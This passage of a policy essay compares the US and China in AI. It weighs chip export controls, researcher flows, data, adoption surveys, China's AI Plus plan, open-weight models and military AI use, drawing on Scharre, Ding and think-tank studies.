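Critics of the controls see other drawbacks. CNAS warned that relying too heavily on restrictions could alienate allies and encourage a rival supply chain beyond American reach. CSIS's *Winning the Tech Race with China Requires More than Restrictions* accepts that limits on chips might gain time but emphasizes education, research and keeping foreign talent more. Buchanan would agree with much of this, since he thinks a lead in compute only gains time.

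In November 2026 a new Commerce Department rule closed the loophole that had let Chinese developers rent American chips in overseas data centres. The rule also requires licences for exports to five countries with a high risk of diversion, most of them in Southeast Asia, and makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories. The Information's headline, *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access*, reflects the immediate reaction, but the rule is only a few weeks old and has not yet had time to affect Chinese models.

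Rhodium Group modelled two American policies on Chinese access to chips. Under the looser policy, Washington lets Chinese firms rent chips through large American cloud companies. Under the stricter one, it enforces limits on renting and smuggling and withdraws licences for Nvidia's H200 chip. In 2027, American computing capacity would be twelve times what Chinese firms could use under the stricter policy, compared with seven times under the looser one. If American capacity is the same in both cases, the stricter policy would remove about two-fifths of the compute Chinese firms could use under the looser one. By 2030, the outcome also depends on how quickly Chinese chipmakers expand.

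| American compute for each unit available to Chinese firms, 2030 | Chinese chipmaking expands slowly | Chinese chipmaking expands quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Looser controls | 5 | 3 |
| Stricter controls | 17 | 5 |

Stricter controls leave the United States further ahead in both columns. But that comparison treats China's chipmaking as independent of American policy, which Scharre and other critics dispute. If strict controls cause Chinese factories to expand quickly, the United States ends up at five to one, the same as with looser controls and slower Chinese expansion. The case for strict controls therefore depends on whether Beijing is already pushing its chipmakers about as hard as it can. Its refusal to buy American chips that it was allowed to buy suggests that it may be.

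### Where China's researchers go

Scharre's figure of over 90 per cent covers Chinese students who had already earned a doctorate in the United States, so it can stay high even if fewer students come. It also leaves out the many researchers who train and work in China. Adamson, Khan and colleagues point out in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China* that China produces more doctorates in science and engineering than the United States, and Wang thinks it also has more AI researchers.

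Accounts from 2026 broadly agree with Scharre about those who do go. Wang writes that American laboratories still attract many Chinese researchers with higher salaries and far more compute. Lohn says that the United States has a good record of keeping foreign talent, but that its policies have driven some away, which has helped China's recruitment programmes. Neither gives a newer figure for how many stay, so the size of these effects is unclear from their accounts. CNA's *Talent, not technology, is reshaping the US-China AI race* (2026) also describes a contest increasingly fought over researchers, engineers and entrepreneurs.

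China's results are some evidence of its talent, because laboratories that stay within months of the frontier on much less compute must employ very capable people, even if distillation has helped them. China can have a strong and growing workforce at home even if most Chinese researchers who go to America stay there. Scharre's case for American strength in talent therefore looks less secure than the 90 per cent figure suggests.

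### Whether data has become a Chinese advantage

Lohn testified at a hearing on China's "expanding strategy for data dominance". He described Chinese companies and agencies buying data from brokers, gathering it through cars and drones, and intercepting it as it crosses Chinese telecoms equipment. He also listed the theft of American government personnel records and of credit data on about half of all Americans.

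These collections are valuable to spies but much less useful to a company training a frontier model, which needs vast amounts of varied text and code. This supports Scharre's point that data for one purpose rarely serves another. Adamson and colleagues note that Chinese developers have the same access to public internet data as American ones. The most useful data Chinese laboratories take from the United States may be the answers of American models, which exist only because American companies used compute to produce them.

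Lohn's more original worry is that know-how could be stolen. Stolen designs are not enough to build an extreme ultraviolet machine, and keeping one running takes decades of experience that has so far existed mainly in engineers' heads. Companies are now writing this knowledge down so that AI agents can use it, which also makes it possible for thieves to copy it. If that happened at a firm like ASML, China's skill at collecting data would help it make chips, and the American lead in compute would shrink.

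### Compute in place of researchers

Scharre lists talent and compute separately, but AI systems now do some of the work of AI researchers. Parrack argues that a country with more chips can therefore run more AI systems doing research, as well as more experiments. He estimates that a laboratory with 3.5 times its rival's compute might do research 1.9 times as fast if their models are equally capable. If so, an American lead in hardware would make up for a shortage of people, and visas for foreign researchers would matter less than Scharre believed.

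Compute and talent were never fully independent. Wang's researchers move to America partly for the chips, so compute attracts talent, and Chinese engineers who make models cheaper to train are using talent in place of compute. Substitution on a large scale would be new. Rhodium Group calls the extreme case full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human help, and considers it not yet possible but perhaps near. Anthropic and many supporters of tighter controls believe the first country to get there could gain a decisive lead. Anthropic's essay on two possible versions of 2028 describes one in which Washington leaves the loopholes open and Chinese firms catch up. Jensen Huang, co-founder of Nvidia, which has a commercial interest in selling chips to China, treats self-improvement as one more step in ordinary progress.

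Diminishing returns to compute limit the argument. They arise because many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Parrack's 1.9 is close to the square root of 3.5, which implies that a laboratory needs about four times the compute to double its speed. Parrack also considers the objection that China might pool its compute in one national project while American companies continue to divide theirs.

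Copying is a more serious problem for the argument. Parrack concedes that the American lead is "functionally illusory" if China can distil American models or steal their weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Faster research would then help both countries. If American laboratories were already working nearly twice as fast as Chinese ones, their lead should be growing quickly. It seems to have grown by a few months at most since early 2025, so either Chinese laboratories are copying much of what American laboratories discover with their extra compute, or AI systems do not yet do enough of the research for compute to replace people.

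## Does using AI widely matter more than building it first?

Ding expects the gains from AI to go to the country that spreads it through its economy, while Scharre expects them to go to the one whose organisations, above all its armed forces, learn to use it. Neither thinks a lead of six to nine months in models is enough. American businesses probably have better foundations for using AI, and Chinese factories have far more robots, but adoption surveys disagree too widely to show which country leads. The two armed forces are even harder to compare, because it is easier to see what they order than what they use.

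### Counting users

The best American figures come from a survey of businesses that the Census Bureau runs every two weeks. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17 and 20 per cent of businesses used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026. TechInformed reports a government estimate of just over 21 per cent for the second quarter. In December 2026, Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* put the share at a quarter of businesses, also citing the Census Bureau.

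These figures aren't comparable with those from before November 2025 because the Census Bureau used to ask whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services" and now asks about "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). A bakery that uses a chatbot only to write its advertisements could answer no to the old question and yes to the new one.

The result also depends on whom a survey asks and how it weights the answers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18 per cent of American firms used AI around the start of 2026, or 32 per cent when larger employers counted for more. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41 per cent of individuals said in November 2025 that they used generative AI for work. The NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* reports that roughly 70 per cent of firms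 had adopted AI, based on identical questions put to senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. A Chinese survey of executives therefore can't be meaningfully compared with the American Census figure.

The closest Chinese equivalents come from private surveys that covered both China and the United States. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* compiles results from the software company SAS, the consultancy McKinsey and Microsoft, along with a count of factory robots.

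| Measure | Source and date | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations using generative AI | SAS, July 2024 | 83% | 65% |
| Organisations using AI | McKinsey, March 2025 | 56% (Greater China) | 57% (North America) |
| Working-age people using AI | Microsoft, November 2025 | 15.4% | 26.3% |
| Factory robots in operation | 2024 | 2,027,200 | 393,700 |

China is well ahead in the first row, level in the second and well behind in the third. Even SAS found American firms slightly ahead in "fully implementing" AI. CSIS concludes that it is unclear whether China has any advantage in diffusion. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute also doubts that China is as far ahead in adoption as many assume, according to the summary of the Hoover Institution's *The US-China AI Race* (2026).

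Counts of individual users also conflict. Officially, 602 million Chinese, or 42.8 per cent of the population, had used a generative AI product in the six months to December 2025. China Innovation Watch concludes that China is behind because an estimated 54.6 per cent of working-age American adults used generative AI, but the Chinese percentage is a share of the whole population, including small children and the very old. CSIS's figures imply that China has about 977 million people of working age. If nine in ten of the 602 million users are of working age, the two countries are roughly level. Microsoft's estimate, from a month earlier, implies only 150 million Chinese users, a quarter of the official number.

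The rapid growth of Chinese use is clearer. The official count rose by 25 percentage points in 2025, while the St. Louis Federal Reserve's measure of American use rose by about ten. Ding's theory is about how quickly a technology spreads, so this growth counts in China's favour. But the official Chinese count includes people who tried a chatbot only once in six months.

### Robots and the cloud

China's strongest result is in factory robots, where it has five times as many as the United States. But its population is more than four times as large, so it has only about a fifth more robots per person. Many industrial robots also repeat fixed movements without any machine learning, so the count is a better measure of automation than of AI use.

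China's interest in physical uses of AI goes beyond older robots. Zhou (2026), in *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms*, describes a RAND study of AI developers. The Chinese companies were more concentrated in robotics, self-driving vehicles, manufacturing and energy, and the American ones in software, health care, scientific research and cybersecurity. The study shows which customers the developers hope to serve, but not how many have bought their products.

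The United States has an advantage in cloud computing. Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell more than half of the world's cloud infrastructure, although that figure measures supply rather than use. CSIS refers to China's "relatively low rate of cloud adoption" but gives no percentage. Cloud services matter for Ding's argument because they let a small company rent software and computing power instead of buying machines and hiring people to run them. The company also needs digital records that an AI system can use, and Ding told UBS in 2026 that China trails richer countries in both cloud services and digital records.

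### AI Plus

Beijing's main attempt to speed up adoption is AI Plus, a plan China's State Council issued in August 2025. It calls for smart devices and AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for their users, to reach a "penetration rate" of over 70 per cent by 2027 and over 90 per cent by 2030. The priority areas include industry, science, public services and government, and the uses range from medical diagnosis to AI that provides "spiritual comfort and companionship". Sheehan, in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, finds the plan's advice on data, computing power and talent vague and largely a repeat of existing policy.

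Targets like these are easy to meet without much economic benefit. A household that replaces its old phones may raise the penetration rate even if nobody in it works differently. Local officials who must report progress also have good reason to buy AI systems before they know how they will use them.

The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* cites a Chinese think tank's count of at least 72 local governments that had deployed DeepSeek's models in early 2025. *Shallow, Narrow, and Slow* (Ding, 2025) translates an investigation of how buyers used the models by Erica Zhao, a reporter for the Chinese technology site Leiphone. Many had bought an "all-in-one machine", a server with DeepSeek already installed. Zhao asked sellers about repeat orders and found only one, from a research institute that bought two more machines. Starting in April, enquiries fell from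 hundreds a day to little more than ten. Large hospitals found that the machines might not support enough users at once, and small hospitals' computer systems were too outdated to connect to the machines.

Ding concluded that state-owned companies and local governments had mostly deployed DeepSeek as a formality. His evidence covers one product over a few months, before AI Plus began, and it would miss firms that used DeepSeek through the cloud. But it shows that organizations can announce many deployments and still make little regular use of them.

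Even real adoption may not produce growth. Guo and Xu (2026) argue in *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution* that the obstacle is a cycle of weak demand, overcapacity and falling prices. A factory that uses AI to make more goods gains little if it can't sell them. This problem lies outside Ding's theory, and it means China could close its diffusion deficit and still fall short of the growth he associates with diffusion.

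### What cheap open models can do

Most leading Chinese laboratories release open-weight models, which anyone can download, adapt and run, while most top American models are available only through the companies that made them. R. David Edelman, a former White House adviser, said in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) that some American companies were uneasy about Chinese models but used them because they cost 5 per cent as much as American ones.

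Luong's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, argues that low prices bring in users, whose improvements attract more users. Developers had made over 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models by March 2026. But downloads and variants are poor measures of use. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* points out that people can run open models on their own machines, so nobody has a full count.

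Open models remove one barrier to adoption, the price of the model. A Chinese manufacturer still has to pay for computing power, digitise its records and find someone who can fit the model to its work. Ding considers finding such people the main bottleneck. He told UBS that he looks at how many people can adapt an open model to an industry's data and show how it would fit into a company's work.

Free models also help China's rivals. Airbnb uses the Chinese model Qwen for customer service, which helps spread the use of AI in the United States. Releasing models openly may bring China influence and customers abroad, but it can't do much to close the gap with the United States at home, because American firms can download the same models. China's policy of open release may also change. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) mentions reports that Beijing was considering export restrictions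 on its advanced models, although Chinese laboratories said they were under no pressure to close their models.

### Whether China is running the same race

If Beijing mainly wants AI in factories and hospitals, the gap in frontier models is a poor measure of its success. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told Congress that Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology that will improve many industries and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any mental task a person can. He made the same point at Brookings.

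Chan accepts that Beijing focuses on applications partly out of necessity. Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Some Chinese founders, including those at DeepSeek, talk about AGI. A government that could afford to pursue both AGI and applications might do so, and Beijing's stated preference for applications doesn't show what it would choose if it had more chips.

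Ding draws a similar contrast but reaches a more favourable conclusion about the United States. In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), he argued that Washington was training for a sprint to AGI when it should prepare for a "diffusion marathon". He repeated this in an early 2026 interview with the South China Morning Post, excerpted in *China vs. USA* (2026). He credited the Trump administration with recognising slow adoption as a problem, but compared its efforts to "treating an ankle sprain while the patient is bleeding out".

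Ding worries about the supply of skills. He told UBS that restrictions on foreign students and cuts to higher education could erode the advantage that helped America overtake Japan in computing. Even so, he thought the United States had a "much larger margin to fail" and that it would be "very surprising" if China led. He would ignore surveys in which nearly every business claims to use AI, and would look instead at job advertisements for AI engineers and at how much text companies pay to have models process. These are better measures of serious use, but he gave no figures comparing the United States and China on either. His forecast still rests mainly on America's older advantages in cloud computing, digital records and links between universities and business.

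### Military systems in use

Scharre described the American and Chinese militaries as evenly placed in 2023 because both had to obtain AI from commercial companies. The Pentagon had found this difficult with Project Maven, which it started in 2017 to analyse drone video with machine learning. Google withdrew the following year after its employees protested, and Scharre told the Council on Foreign Relations that military leaders "panicked" at the thought of losing access to commercial AI. The fear proved exaggerated, since other companies took over the work and Google later returned to defence contracts.

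Purchasing was a more lasting problem. In 2019 the Pentagon awarded Microsoft a cloud contract called JEDI, worth up to $10 billion, to give the whole department modern computing. Amazon challenged the award in court, and the Pentagon cancelled the contract in 2021. It divided the replacement contract among four companies at the end of 2022. The process was harder on smaller firms. Scharre described a machine-learning start-up that had to make a compliance officer one of its first hires and eventually sold itself to General Dynamics, which could afford the cost of compliance.

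Maven did become a working system. In February 2024 an official at US Central Command told Bloomberg that its algorithms had helped identify targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria. More recent American news is mostly about contracts and access. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and that December it opened a website, GenAI.mil, to give about three million staff access to commercial models. This access could save a lot of office work, but it isn't evidence that units fight differently.

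The best evidence on China comes from purchasing documents. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick, 2026) describes a CSET study of thousands of them. The Chinese military has asked for drone swarms, robotic dogs, software that tracks satellites and systems that help commanders make decisions. DeepSeek's models appear repeatedly in the documents. Many requests are for small sums on short deadlines, which Bresnick reads as a cheap way to find out what works. This approach is sensible and quicker than the Pentagon's JEDI cloud contract, but the requests don't prove that suppliers delivered or that soldiers use the products.

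Trials can mislead too. Scharre describes a robot that a Pentagon research team had trained to detect people walking. Marines then had to reach it undetected from 300 metres away, and all of them succeeded. Two somersaulted the whole way and another hid under a cardboard box. An army that bought such a robot because it tested well would be fielding a system that a real enemy could easily defeat.

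Bresnick suggests that China may be especially keen on AI decision aids because its strategists distrust their own inexperienced officers. If the aids worked, AI would make up for a weak institution, whereas Scharre expects weak institutions to waste AI. But inexperienced officers may be bad at recognising when the aids' advice is wrong.

The United States has the better record of proven use of AI, partly because it has been fighting, while China has not fought a major war since 1979. Scharre's claim of a level playing field is therefore still plausible as a description of each side's effort, but less plausible as a description of what each has shown it can do in combat.

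### If AI spreads faster than electricity did

Ding and Scharre both expect adoption to take a long time. Many people in American national security expect AGI within a few years and think the first country to build it will gain a permanent technological lead and a decisive military advantage. If they are right, a six-month lead could decide the contest before adoption had time to matter.

An essay in Lawfare replies that knowledge leaks to rivals, and that no country can win the AI race permanently short of conquering a peaceful rival. China has stayed within months of the American frontier, which supports the point about leaks. This is weaker evidence about a future in which AI systems improve their successors, since the leader might then gain more in six months than its rival could copy.

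Some military uses also need little institutional change. A small team with a much better model might break into an enemy's networks without waiting for the rest of the army to reform. Edelman, who thinks AI's power lies in its diffusion, makes an exception for a few "critical but narrow" national security applications. In those areas, a short lead could matter a lot even if Ding is right about the economy.

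The economic version of the objection is that AI will spread much faster than electricity, which took about four decades to raise American productivity. Use has spread quickly, and CSIS cites Microsoft's claim that no general-purpose technology has ever spread faster. But in the four-country survey that found 70 per cent of firms using AI, the effects on employment and productivity were still small. Ding would expect this, because people can start using a chatbot in an afternoon but take years to reorganise a company around it. The survey ended in January 2026, so it doesn't cover the effects of later models.

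Very fast adoption could also provoke a backlash. Singer argues in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* that AI Plus might bring both huge growth and social unrest. Ding told UBS that a single serious accident could set adoption back for years, as safety fears did with nuclear power.

If AI systems become able to integrate themselves into factories and offices, the cost of computing power may hold companies back more than a shortage of engineers. That would still favour the United States, but because of its chips rather than its universities and community colleges.
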